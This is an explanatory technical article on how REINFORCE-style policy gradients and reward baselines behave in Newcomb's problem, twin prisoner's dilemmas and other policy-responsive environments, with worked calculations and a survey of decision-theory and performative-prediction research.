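# How variance reduction in policy gradient training affects causal and policy-level decision making

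## What are policy gradients, baselines and Newcomb-like problems?

Policy gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that make a system's actions more likely when they earn a high reward, a number that scores the result. Engineers use them to train robots and language models. Each update is noisy because it is based on a few random samples, so practitioners add techniques that reduce the noise and, in theory, leave the average update unchanged. Newcomb-like problems, which come from philosophy, are decision problems in which an action is evidence about something it does not cause, such as a prediction made yesterday. The main theories of rational choice disagree about what to do in them. A system trained by policy gradient can face such problems when its environment responds to how it tends to act.

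### Policy gradients and their noise

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers (its parameters) determine the probabilities. A language model is a policy because, for any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Sampling means drawing an action at random according to these probabilities.

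The classic policy gradient algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It samples an action a, observes the reward R, and then changes the parameters by

step size × R × ∇log π(a).

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and ∇log π(a), the score, is the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A reward of 10 produces an update ten times as large as a reward of 1, and a negative reward lowers the action's probability. A policy samples its common actions more often than its rare ones, which would give the common ones more total weight in the updates. The gradient of the logarithm corrects for this because it equals the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, and the division cancels the effect of sampling frequency.

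The reward enters this formula as a plain number, so the method doesn't require knowing how the environment produced it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives this as the reason the method works with simulators, physical robots and human preference scores.

REINFORCE's gradient estimates point in the right direction on average, but they vary so much from sample to sample that learning can be slow, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). Part of the problem is how the algorithm assigns credit to actions. Bista describes a robot that takes ten actions before it reaches a goal. The basic algorithm then makes all ten more likely, including any irrelevant actions and any harmful ones that a later action corrected. The same problem applies to every word of a long answer when a language model receives a single reward for the whole answer.

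The size of the rewards also creates noise, as an example made for this reference shows. Suppose a policy has two equally likely actions. Action A always earns 101 and action B always earns 100, and a single parameter (the log-odds of A) controls the choice. The score is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so REINFORCE moves the parameter by +50.5 or −50, ignoring the step size. The average update is +0.25, which correctly favours A, but each individual update is about 200 times larger. Subtracting 100.5 from every reward changes the update to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for A and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 for B. The average is still +0.25, but the update no longer varies.

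The subtracted number is a baseline, b, and the update becomes

(R − b)∇log π(a).

Statisticians call the general method a control variate. Subtracting a correlated quantity whose mean is known lowers the variance without changing the average. The baseline must not depend on the action taken, a condition that will be important later. A poorly chosen baseline may not reduce variance at all, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. In the example above, a baseline of −1,000 would keep the average at 0.25 but make the swings eleven times larger.

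Three related terms recur in the literature:

- The advantage is the reward minus the baseline, R − b. It measures how much better an action did than expected. In the stricter definition that Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis, uses, it is the expected reward after that action minus the expected reward of the policy in the same situation.
- A critic is a learned estimate of expected reward. Training uses it as the baseline, or in place of rewards that have not yet arrived.
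- Advantage normalization divides the advantages by their standard deviation within a group or batch of samples, usually after subtracting their mean. It keeps updates to a steady size, though Bista cautions that it changes the exact gradient, which a proper baseline does not.

### Environments that respond to the policy

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that rewards depend on the situation and the action taken. In a policy-responsive environment, they also depend on the probabilities the policy assigns to actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) formalizes such environments, with the self-driving car as its main example.

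Imagine a trial in which a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day, so they treat it the same either way. Careful days bring fewer accidents but somewhat longer journeys, and careful driving comes out ahead overall. A manufacturer then releases a whole fleet of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn this and start to cut in, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety gain. The trial compared careful and aggressive days while the car's reputation stayed fixed, so it could not measure how a policy of always driving carefully would change that reputation.

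Some drivers already behave like this. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her*, a driver named Rojas says she goes ahead of Waymo's driverless taxis even when they reached the stop sign first, because she knows they will stop. Wilkins reports in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* that Waymo has experimented with making its cars "confidently assertive".

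### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

Newcomb's problem reduces this situation to one choice. The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A predictor examines a person and then sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the person to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expects the person to take both. After the contents are fixed, the person takes either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

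Bell and colleagues adapted the problem to learning systems. Let p be the policy's probability of one-boxing. The transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. One-boxing then earns 10p on average, and two-boxing earns 5 + 10p. At any given p, two-boxing earns 5 more. But p itself fills the box. The average reward of the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

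which grows with p. A policy that always two-boxes earns 5, and a policy that always one-boxes earns 10. (The sum is a calculation made for this reference; Bell and colleagues state its upshot, that always one-boxing is the optimal policy.)

The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a copy of the agent. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, an August 2026 research note on a language model, uses a version in which two copies of a model read the same prompt and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 point and the defector gets 2. A copy that cooperates therefore gives up one point so that the other gains two. Because the copies share weights and a prompt, they have the same probability p of cooperating, but each draws its own action.

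The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, recount. The arithmetic bears him out (the dilemma's column, like the averages, is a calculation made for this reference):

| | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| p is the probability of | one-boxing | cooperating |
| Average reward for that action | 10p | 2p − 1 |
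| Average reward for the other action | 5 + 10p | 2p |
| Gain from the other action at fixed p | 5 | 1 |
| Average reward of the whole policy | 5 + 5p | p |

### What the decision theories advise

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal consequences, treating any prediction already made as fixed. It takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because the second box adds to its payoff whatever the opaque box contains. It defects against its twin because defecting earns one more point whatever the twin does. Two-boxing and defecting are also the only ratifiable policies in these problems. A policy is ratifiable if every action it chooses is best given that the policy is in place.

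Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good an outcome you would expect on learning that you had done them, including what they reveal about predictions. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates the expected payoffs for the original dollar amounts. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, people who take one box can expect $900,000 and people who take both can expect $101,000. EDT favours taking one box if the accuracy is above 50.05%. By similar reasoning, it usually favours cooperating with a twin, because cooperating is evidence that the twin cooperated too.

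Policy-level reasoning selects the policy that does best when the environment's response to that policy is counted. In both problems, this means maximizing the last row of the table, which gives p = 1 (always one-box, always cooperate). Updateless decision theory and functional decision theory both recommend roughly this. In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, the agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function that the twin also computes, and chooses the output that would turn out best.

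This theory differs from EDT, although the two agree here. Suppose that a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. A simple EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent smokes because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of the agent's decision.

EDT's advice also depends on what the agent knows about itself, which makes it harder to infer a model's decision theory from its behaviour. Suppose a model has measured its own cooperation rate, p, and knows it exactly. Its twin has the same p, so learning that it drew "cooperate" this time tells the model nothing more about the twin's draw, and EDT recommends defection. If the model knows only that p is either 0 or 1, it can infer the twin's action from its own, and EDT recommends cooperation. *Kimi likes causal decision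 theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows that, between these cases, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, EDT favours cooperation only if uncertainty about p accounts for more than half of the variance in the agent's action. Even if the model knows nothing about p and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, EDT recommends defection. The twin is then two-thirds likely to cooperate if the model cooperates and one-third likely if it defects, so the expected payoff is 1/3 for cooperating and 2/3 for defecting.

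Much also depends on what counts as an option. Neal mentions a variant from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in which the person chooses a probability p of one-boxing and the predictor fills the box with that same probability. Applied to the choice of p, EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0.

Philosophers still dispute which advice is right. Neal argues for two-boxing when the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns, but makes an exception for a predictor that simulates the person's thoughts. The person might then be the simulation, in which case choosing one box would cause the real box to be full. Critics of one-boxing usually object that the problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a predictable action, regardless of how the person arrived at it. Studying training does not require settling this dispute. A policy has a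 decision-theoretic disposition if it tends to act as one of the theories advises, even if it does not endorse the theory in words or contain any argument for it.

### Two kinds of predictor

There are two kinds of predictor, and they reward different behaviour. A policy-reading predictor has access to the action probabilities but has no information about which action will be drawn. Bell and colleagues use this kind, and a twin that samples separately is another example. An action-matching predictor's forecast correlates with the action drawn.

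A calculation made for this reference shows how much turns on the difference. Take Bell and colleagues' payoffs and a policy that one-boxes half the time. A policy-reading predictor fills the opaque box in half of all rounds, whichever action comes up. The rounds with one-boxing average 5 and the rounds with two-boxing average 10. Now substitute an action-matching predictor that is right 90% of the time. The rounds with one-boxing average 9, and the rounds with two-boxing average 6. An algorithm that reinforces whatever earned more would see opposite lessons in the two sets of records. (With these payoffs the order flips at an accuracy of 75%.)

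A predictor's success rate does not show which kind it is. Neal imagines a population in which half the people take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart and always predicts the more likely action is right 80% of the time. A person who knows their own probability is 0.8 can work out that the opaque box is full, whichever action they end up taking. Actions and predictions are therefore correlated across the population but independent for any one person.

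If the agent is software, a predictor that has the model's weights and prompt can calculate the probability of each action. If it also has the random seed, it can rerun the computation and get the action itself. Bell and colleagues consider a predictor that reads the policy more realistic for AI, because an AI system can at least act pseudo-randomly, while anyone with its source code can predict the distribution of its actions. They note that most philosophical versions instead have a predictor of fixed accuracy and an agent that cannot randomize unpredictably, and that ordinary reinforcement learning theory already covers this case because the expected reward then depends only on the action.

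When p is 0 or 1, a predictor that reads the policy knows which action the agent will take, so the two kinds of predictor are equivalent. But in policy gradient training the agent learns by trying both actions, so p is between 0 and 1 for most of a run, and the difference between the predictors matters.

A baseline is meant only to cut noise. The standard theory suggests that a proper one should not change which of these behaviours training produces, because it leaves the average update unchanged. That reasoning requires the baseline to be independent of the action. A prediction that matches the action, or a twin whose reward enters the baseline, might break this independence. Even when the average update is identical, runs with more or less noise may produce different policies.

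## What does a policy gradient reinforce when the environment responds to the policy?

When the environment responds to the policy, REINFORCE's average update follows only part of the gradient of average reward, even without a baseline. In Newcomb's problem, the omitted part is larger and has the opposite sign.

### The term that REINFORCE omits

Training aims to raise J(θ), the average reward of the policy with parameters θ, and the policy gradient theorem justifies using REINFORCE to do this. The theorem's proof assumes that the parameters affect rewards only by changing which actions the policy takes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states explicitly that the reward terms and the transition terms (the probabilities of moving from one situation to another) do not depend on θ, so their derivatives are zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the "magic"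 of the theorem, because training can improve a policy while treating the world as an unknown source of samples.

The assumption fails when a predictor reads the policy. Take a problem with a single situation, and write r(a, π) for the average reward of action a while policy π is in place. The average reward of the policy is

J(θ) = Σ π(a) r(a, π),

summed over the actions. Both factors now depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

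∇J = Σ ∇π(a) r(a, π) + Σ π(a) ∇r(a, π).

The first term, the score term, changes the action probabilities and holds the environment's response fixed. Since ∇π(a) equals π(a)∇log π(a), the score term is the average of r(a, π)∇log π(a) over sampled actions, which is REINFORCE's average update. The second term, the environment-response term, holds the action probabilities fixed and measures how the rewards change as the environment reacts to a new policy. REINFORCE has no estimate of this term because it observes only the value of each reward, not how that value would have differed under another θ.

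In Newcomb's problem, with p as the probability of one-boxing, the score term is the difference between the two actions' rewards, 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5. The environment-response term is +10, because each action's reward rises by 10 as p goes from 0 to 1. The two add up to +5, the slope of 5 + 5p. The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way (all the figures are calculations made for this reference):

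| Slope with respect to p | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Score term (REINFORCE's average update) | −5 | −1 |
| Environment-response term (omitted) | +10 | +2 |
| True slope of average reward | +5 | +1 |

If training adjusts the log-odds of one-boxing instead of p itself, every entry is multiplied by p(1 − p), which changes the sizes but not the signs. At p = 0.5, REINFORCE's average step is then −1.25, while the true slope is +1.25. A run that starts there and follows the average update drifts towards two-boxing, and its average reward falls from 7.5 to 5.

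Most tasks have more than one situation, and the environment can then respond through its transitions as well as its rewards. Other drivers who cut in on a cautious car change the traffic it meets next. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derived the gradient for this general case. At each step it contains

A(∇log π + ∇log P) + ∇r,

where A is the advantage and P is the probability of the transition that occurred. The first product is the classical policy gradient. The other two terms measure how transitions and rewards shift with the policy, and a training method that includes them needs some way to estimate those shifts.

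### Why the omission looks causal

The policy stays fixed while REINFORCE collects a batch of samples, so only chance determines which action is sampled. A policy-reading predictor has already set the contents of the box according to p, so the sampled action carries no information about them. Similarly, a randomized drug trial assigns the drug by coin flip so that nothing else can explain a difference between the groups. REINFORCE therefore measures the causal effect of an action with the policy held fixed, which is the comparison CDT uses to evaluate actions.

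Suppose a policy cooperates with a copy of itself 90% of the time. The copy cooperates in 90% of rounds whichever action the policy draws, so cooperating earns 0.8 on average and defecting earns 1.8. Training therefore makes defection more likely. Defection earns this much only because the policy rarely defects, but the comparison between the two actions doesn't reflect that.

The learner does not correct itself as rewards decline, because the decline is the same for both actions. In Newcomb's problem, when p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the reward for one-boxing falls from 9 to 1 and the reward for two-boxing falls from 14 to 6. The score averages zero over the policy's own actions, so any amount that every action earns equally drops out of the average update. The benefit of being a predictable one-boxer is such an amount, because it raises the reward of both actions equally.

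This argument is about the behaviour that training favours in its own environments. Whether the trained model then applies causal reasoning to unfamiliar problems is a separate, empirical question.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for value-based learners, which choose actions by estimating the future reward that follows each action in each situation. These estimates, called Q-values, are stored in a table or network. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest Q-value, except in a small fraction of trials, when it chooses at random. A softmax learner chooses actions with higher Q-values more often, and as its "temperature" falls, it gradually concentrates on the action with the highest Q-value.

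The central concept, ratifiability, has a strong and a weak form. A policy is strongly ratifiable, the ordinary sense of the term, if every action it ever takes is best given that policy. It is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes have equal expected reward, even if some action it never takes would do better. Any policy that always takes the same action, such as always one-boxing, is weakly ratifiable because there is only one reward to compare. Always one-boxing isn't strongly ratifiable, because two-boxing would earn 15 against a predictor that expects one-boxing.

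Bell and colleagues proved that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be strongly ratifiable. The theorem assumes that the learner eventually takes the actions it rates highest and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning and SARSA meet the second condition if they keep exploring, use suitable learning rates and face an environment that responds continuously to the policy. The result holds because if another action were better under the final policy, the learner would discover this through continued trials and move away from that policy. If a learner stops trying some actions, its final policy need only be weakly ratifiable, so it could keep one-boxing indefinitely.

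Strongly ratifiable policies always exist in continuous environments, but they range from the best policy available to the worst. Bell and colleagues' other examples illustrate this:

- In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and Death goes to each with the probability that the policy does. Escaping earns 10 and meeting Death earns 0.
- In the Coordination Game, the agent plays against an opponent with the same policy. They earn 2 if both play a, 1 if both play b, and 0 otherwise.
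- In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent also has the same policy, a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10.

| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policies (average reward) | Best policy (average reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always two-box (5) | Always one-box (10) |
| Death in Damascus | Each city half the time (5) | The same (5) |
| Coordination Game | Always a (2); always b (1); a one-third of the time (2/3) | Always a (2) |
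| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Each move one-third of the time (−3) | Always the same move (0) |

In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the only strongly ratifiable policy has the lowest average reward of any policy. An agent that always plays rock always draws, but this policy is not ratifiable because playing paper would win. The average rewards were calculated for this reference.

### Learners that never settle

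The theorem limits which policies a learner can converge to, but some learners never converge. An ε-greedy learner cannot converge in Death in Damascus, because the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture and the algorithm always makes one action more likely than the other. Softmax learners can mix, and Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant with unequal payoffs, in which the ratifiable policy, also the best one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Over at least 20,000 runs at each of many cooling rates, the learner converged reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough.

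Slow cooling does not always make a learner's policy converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action environment, the Repellor Problem, whose only strongly ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and in which a softmax learner close to that mixture learns to play less evenly. They proved that the learner's policy almost surely never converges. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, both the softmax and ε-greedy learners kept switching between moves, and the ε-greedy learner took longer to make each successive switch. They conjecture that neither learner converges in that game.

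They left policy gradient algorithms to later work. The two-term split carries much of their result over, at least for a problem with one situation and a policy that has a separate adjustable number for each action. A calculation made for this reference shows that REINFORCE's average update to the number for action a is then

π(a) × [r(a, π) − J].

The average update is zero only if every action either has probability zero or earns exactly the average. The policies that meet this condition are the weakly ratifiable ones, including always one-boxing. But always one-boxing is unstable. At p = 0.99, the average step in log-odds is about −0.05, a small step towards two-boxing. With two actions, a run that starts with both possible and follows the average update exactly can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy.

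Policy gradients also have some of the same successes and failures. In Death in Damascus, swapping the action and the prediction leaves the reward unchanged. Whenever this holds, the score term and the omitted term are equal, so REINFORCE moves in the right direction with half the true slope. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, a policy that plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each earns −2.7 from rock, against its overall average of −2.97. Training therefore makes rock more common and pushes the policy further from the even mixture.

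There is no general limit to how much the omission can reduce the policy's reward. Bell and colleagues describe an environment in which action 1 always earns exactly 1 more than action 2, but both lose 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of action 1. The best policy has p = 0.505 and earns about 0.5. The score term is +1 everywhere, so REINFORCE keeps pushing p towards 1, where the policy earns −24.

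This correspondence has limits. A neural network shares parameters between situations, so an update in one can shift behaviour in another. Real training runs also take finite steps based on noisy samples. Near p = 1 they rarely sample two-boxing, so they could stay at one-boxing for a long time.

### Stable and optimal policies

The same distinction appears in research on performative prediction, where predictions influence the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes default more likely. The paper defines a performatively optimal model as the one with the lowest average error when each model is tested on the data that its own use produces. A performatively stable model has the lowest average error when all models are tested on the data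 that the stable model's use produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model.

Their simplest example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The forecaster chooses θ, which sets how far the forecast departs from 50%. With an underlying bias of μ and a feedback strength of ε, the stable choice is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. The optimal forecast is more extreme than the resulting data justify, because extreme forecasts make the coin more predictable.

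A policy is performatively stable if, in the environment it induces, no other policy would earn more. In a problem with one situation, this is the same as strong ratifiability, because with the environment held fixed, a policy does best by putting all its probability on the best actions. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is performatively stable and one-boxing is performatively optimal.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split the gradient in this setting into the same two parts. One accounts for the change in the model with the data distribution held fixed, and the other for the resulting shift in the data. Repeated gradient descent, in which the developer deploys a model, collects new data and takes a gradient step, uses only the first part. In their worked example, its stable point is exactly twice the optimum. Full retraining at every round does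 worse, and can alternate forever between the two most extreme models. This resembles the ε-greedy learner in Death in Damascus, which also responds to each change by switching completely.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together if the data respond only mildly to the model and the loss function is sufficiently curved. Newcomb's problem lacks this curvature because average reward is linear in p when the contents of the box are fixed. The best response is therefore always an extreme value of p, and the stable and optimal policies are at opposite extremes.

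In 2023, *Performative Reinforcement Learning* extended these ideas to sequential decisions and addressed a question close to the one Bell and colleagues had left open about policy gradients. It shows that repeatedly optimizing a regularized objective (one with an added penalty that supplies curvature) converges to a performatively stable policy if the transitions meet certain conditions. It also analyzes a learner that takes gradient steps instead of optimizing fully.

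Training can converge to a stable policy that earns less than the maximum reward. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) points out that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for performative optimality. In Newcomb's problem, for example, two-boxing is stable but earns a reward of only 5, while one-boxing is unstable but earns the maximum of 10.

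### Arguments that learners one-box

Several authors have argued that ordinary learning leads to one-boxing instead. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) considers an agent that follows the law of effect, meaning that when it meets a familiar kind of problem, it does whatever high rewards have followed in the past. The paper shows that this procedure results in EDT, because the agent compares the average reward that followed each action, which is the comparison EDT makes.

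The result doesn't conflict with the two-term split, because EDT's advice depends on the record of past rounds. The first two rows below recall the earlier comparison of predictors, and the third is a further calculation made for this reference:

| Past rounds | Average after one-boxing | Average after two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Action-matching predictor, 90% accurate, p = 0.5 | 9 | 6 |
| Policy-reading predictor, p = 0.5 throughout | 5 | 10 |
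| Policy-reading predictor, half the rounds at p = 0.9 and half at p = 0.1 | 8.2 | 6.8 |

In the first case, the prediction depends on the action, so r(a, π) is 9 or 6 and the omitted term is zero. REINFORCE therefore learns to one-box, which agrees with Oesterheld. In the second case, the law of effect favors two-boxing, as EDT does for an agent that knows its own p.

The two kinds of learning differ in the third case. Most one-boxing rounds come from the period when the policy usually one-boxed and the box was usually full. Across all the rounds, one-boxing therefore correlates with high reward, even though two-boxing earned 5 more within each period. REINFORCE doesn't pool the rounds this way because it compares actions sampled from the current policy. A value-based learner with a long memory could pool them for a time, but if it settled on one-boxing and kept exploring, new samples would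 eventually outweigh the old ones.

Bell and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what the learner assigns values to. In the earlier work, including Oesterheld's, the learner assigns values to whatever it chooses, which may be a whole policy. It then converges to the policy with the highest expected reward among those it considers. In Bell and colleagues' setting, the learner has a policy but assigns values to individual actions. If the learner instead picked a value of p in each trial and recorded the average reward, it would find that p = 1 earns the most.

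In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy argued that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing if it faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". Finnveden replied that model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards without building a model of the environment, learns EDT's policy in most or all situations.

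Kosoy's later comments in the same discussion narrow the claim. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent converges to one-boxing, because one-boxing for long enough causes the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent converges to two-boxing. Kosoy adds that a predictor that responds to probabilities is a harder problem, because the agent can hardly discover the dependence from experience.

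Ordinary decision theory can justify one-boxing when the predictor learns from past choices. Suppose it puts 10 in the box whenever the agent one-boxed in the previous round. One-boxing then lowers the current reward by 5 and raises the next by 10, so it is the better choice if the agent values the next round's reward more than half as much as the current one. A policy gradient that credits each action with later rewards captures this benefit through the score term. If training instead treats every round as a separate episode, it credits the extra 10 to the next round's action, whichever that is, and the average update favours two-boxing again.

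Kosoy proposed learning with incomplete models, which describe some features of an environment and leave the rest unspecified. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents in this tradition on Newcomb's problem with predictors of varying accuracy. The agents consistently chose the best probability of one-boxing. But they had full information about the reward structure, so the experiment shows that they can plan for a predictor's response, but not whether they could learn about it from rewards.

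Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that learning only from what actually happened pushes an agent towards EDT, while also learning from what would have happened under other actions pushes it towards CDT. That holds for the predictor Casper describes, which reliably predicts the agent's actions. If the predictor instead reads the policy, the rewards the agent actually receives are enough to favour two-boxing. Because actions are sampled at random, the rounds in which the policy one-boxes show what it would have earned by one-boxing in the other rounds.

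Casper also suggests that policy gradients would produce updateless behaviour if they credited each action with the rewards of the whole episode, including those that came before it. Suppose a rescuer pays the agent 10 in advance with probability p, where p is the policy's probability of handing back 1 afterwards. The average reward is 10p − p = 9p, so the best policy always hands back the 1. Crediting the whole episode gives an average of 10p − 1 for handing it back and 10p for keeping it, so the score term is still −1, which favours keeping it. The advance payment does not depend on which action is drawn afterwards, so including it adds noise to the update without changing its average. Standard implementations leave earlier rewards out for this reason.

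## Does subtracting a baseline change the average update?

Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update if the baseline does not depend on the sampled action and the samples come from the current policy. This holds even when the environment responds to the policy. Under these conditions, a good baseline makes REINFORCE's updates less noisy without changing their average push towards two-boxing or defecting.

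### The proof and its two conditions

A baseline is a control variate, and Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, interpret critics in the same way. If f is the quantity whose average you want and φ is the quantity you subtract, the variance of the difference is

Var(f − φ) = Var(f) − 2Cov(f, φ) + Var(φ),

so the subtraction helps if f and φ are strongly enough correlated. In REINFORCE, f is R∇log π(a) and φ is b∇log π(a). The average of φ is zero, so subtracting it leaves the average of f unchanged.

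To see why it is zero, write the average as a sum over actions, weighting each by the probability that the policy samples it:

E[b∇log π(a)] = Σ π(a) × b × ∇π(a)/π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b∇1 = 0.

The last steps work because the probabilities always add up to 1, so any increase in some of them must be matched by an equal decrease in the others. Weaver and Tao (2013) give this proof in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which dates from 2001, and credit the result to Ronald Williams.

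The proof needs two conditions:

- Action independence: given what the policy observes, b must have the same average value whichever action the policy draws. Otherwise b cannot move outside the sum.
- On-policy sampling: the samples must come from the current policy. Otherwise the π(a) that weights each action does not cancel the π(a) in the denominator of the score.

The baseline can depend on almost anything except the sampled action, including the prompt and the policy's own probabilities. A running average of past rewards is also valid, because past rewards do not depend on the action drawn now. If rewards are falling, the average will be too high because it lags behind, but that affects only the variance of the update.

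A baseline can use information that the policy lacks. In Newcomb's problem with a policy-reading predictor, the contents of the opaque box are a valid baseline because the predictor filled the box without knowing which action the policy would draw. Subtracting the contents always leaves one-boxing with an advantage of 0 and two-boxing with an advantage of 5. With an action-matching predictor, the same baseline would violate action independence.

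### When rewards depend on the policy

The proof doesn't use the reward, so it holds even when the reward depends on the policy. The average of (R − b)∇log π(a) is still the score term, Σ ∇π(a) r(a, π), which omits the environment-response term.

Training moves towards defection with or without subtracting the average reward, but raw scores make it noisier, according to a reply to a commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*. The commenter had asked whether subtracting the average, which can seem to discard the information that would favour cooperation, makes "everyone cooperates" indistinguishable from "everyone defects", and was told that it does.

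No valid baseline could reverse the average update in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because the subtracted quantity would have to depend on the action. For example, subtracting 2 more after defecting than after cooperating would restore the true slope. But that penalizes defection, so it changes the game the policy is learning to play.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma at p = 0.9

Take the earlier example of a policy that cooperates with its twin 90% of the time, where cooperating earns 0.8 on average and defecting 1.8. If training adjusts the log-odds of cooperating, also called the logit, the score is 1 − p = 0.1 after cooperating and −p = −0.9 after defecting. Without a baseline, the update is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 after cooperating and 1.8 × (−0.9) = −1.62 after defecting. The average is

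0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × (−1.62) = −0.09.

The table repeats the calculation for the policy's average reward, 0.9, and for a third baseline, 1.7 (all the figures are calculations made for this reference):

| Baseline | Update after cooperating | Update after defecting | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.08 | −1.62 | −0.09 | 0.260 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.09 | 0.058 |
| 1.7 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |

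A baseline equal to the average reward removes more than three-quarters of the variance, and a baseline of 1.7 removes all of it. The average update stays at −0.09, although the true slope of average reward is +0.09. With a baseline of 1.7, every update therefore moves the policy towards defection by the same amount.

A baseline does change individual updates. Without a baseline, nine updates in ten raise the probability of cooperating, and the tenth lowers it by much more. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) points out that a baseline has no effect on exact gradients but can strongly affect training that relies on samples.

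These variances assume that each action receives its expected reward. If the reward instead depends on a single draw of the twin's action, the variance rises by 0.032 in every row. A constant baseline can't remove this noise because it comes from the twin's randomness. A baseline that depends on the twin's action could remove it, and is valid as long as the two copies draw their actions independently.

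### The baseline with the least variance

The constant baseline that minimizes the variance of REINFORCE's update in a problem with one situation is

b* = E[‖∇log π(a)‖² R] / E[‖∇log π(a)‖²].

This is the average reward, weighted by the squared length of the score. Rare actions have long scores, so they get more weight than their frequency alone would give them. In the example above, the policy defects in one round out of ten, but defection gets nine-tenths of the weight, so the weighted average is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.7.

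Researchers took some time to find this formula. Weaver and Tao recount that Richard Sutton proposed the average reward as a baseline in 1984, based on experiments. Williams later proved that baselines introduce no bias, but in 1992 he still found "no basis for choosing among various choices of reinforcement baseline". Peter Dayan had already solved the two-action case in 1990. His formula multiplies each action's expected reward by the probability of the other action, which again gives 1.7 here. A 1998 paper by Marbach and Tsitsiklis still stated that any baseline other than the average reward would bias the update, but Weaver and Tao showed that this supposed bias is zero.

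Weaver and Tao studied tasks in which actions also affect later rewards. They argued that the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, approaches 1. In their experiment with a three-state system, the best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 and very close to the average reward at 0.99.

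Greensmith and colleagues derived the best baseline for each observation the policy might receive, and calculated the cost of using a different one. For a constant baseline in a problem with one situation, the extra variance is

E[‖∇log π(a)‖²] × (b − b*)².

In the example, the first factor is 0.09, so a baseline of 0.9 raises the variance 0.09 × 0.8² = 0.058 above its minimum, as in the table. The average reward is a good choice when the size of the score is nearly independent of the reward. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, b* is 3p − 1 and the average reward is p, so they are equal only at p = 0.5.

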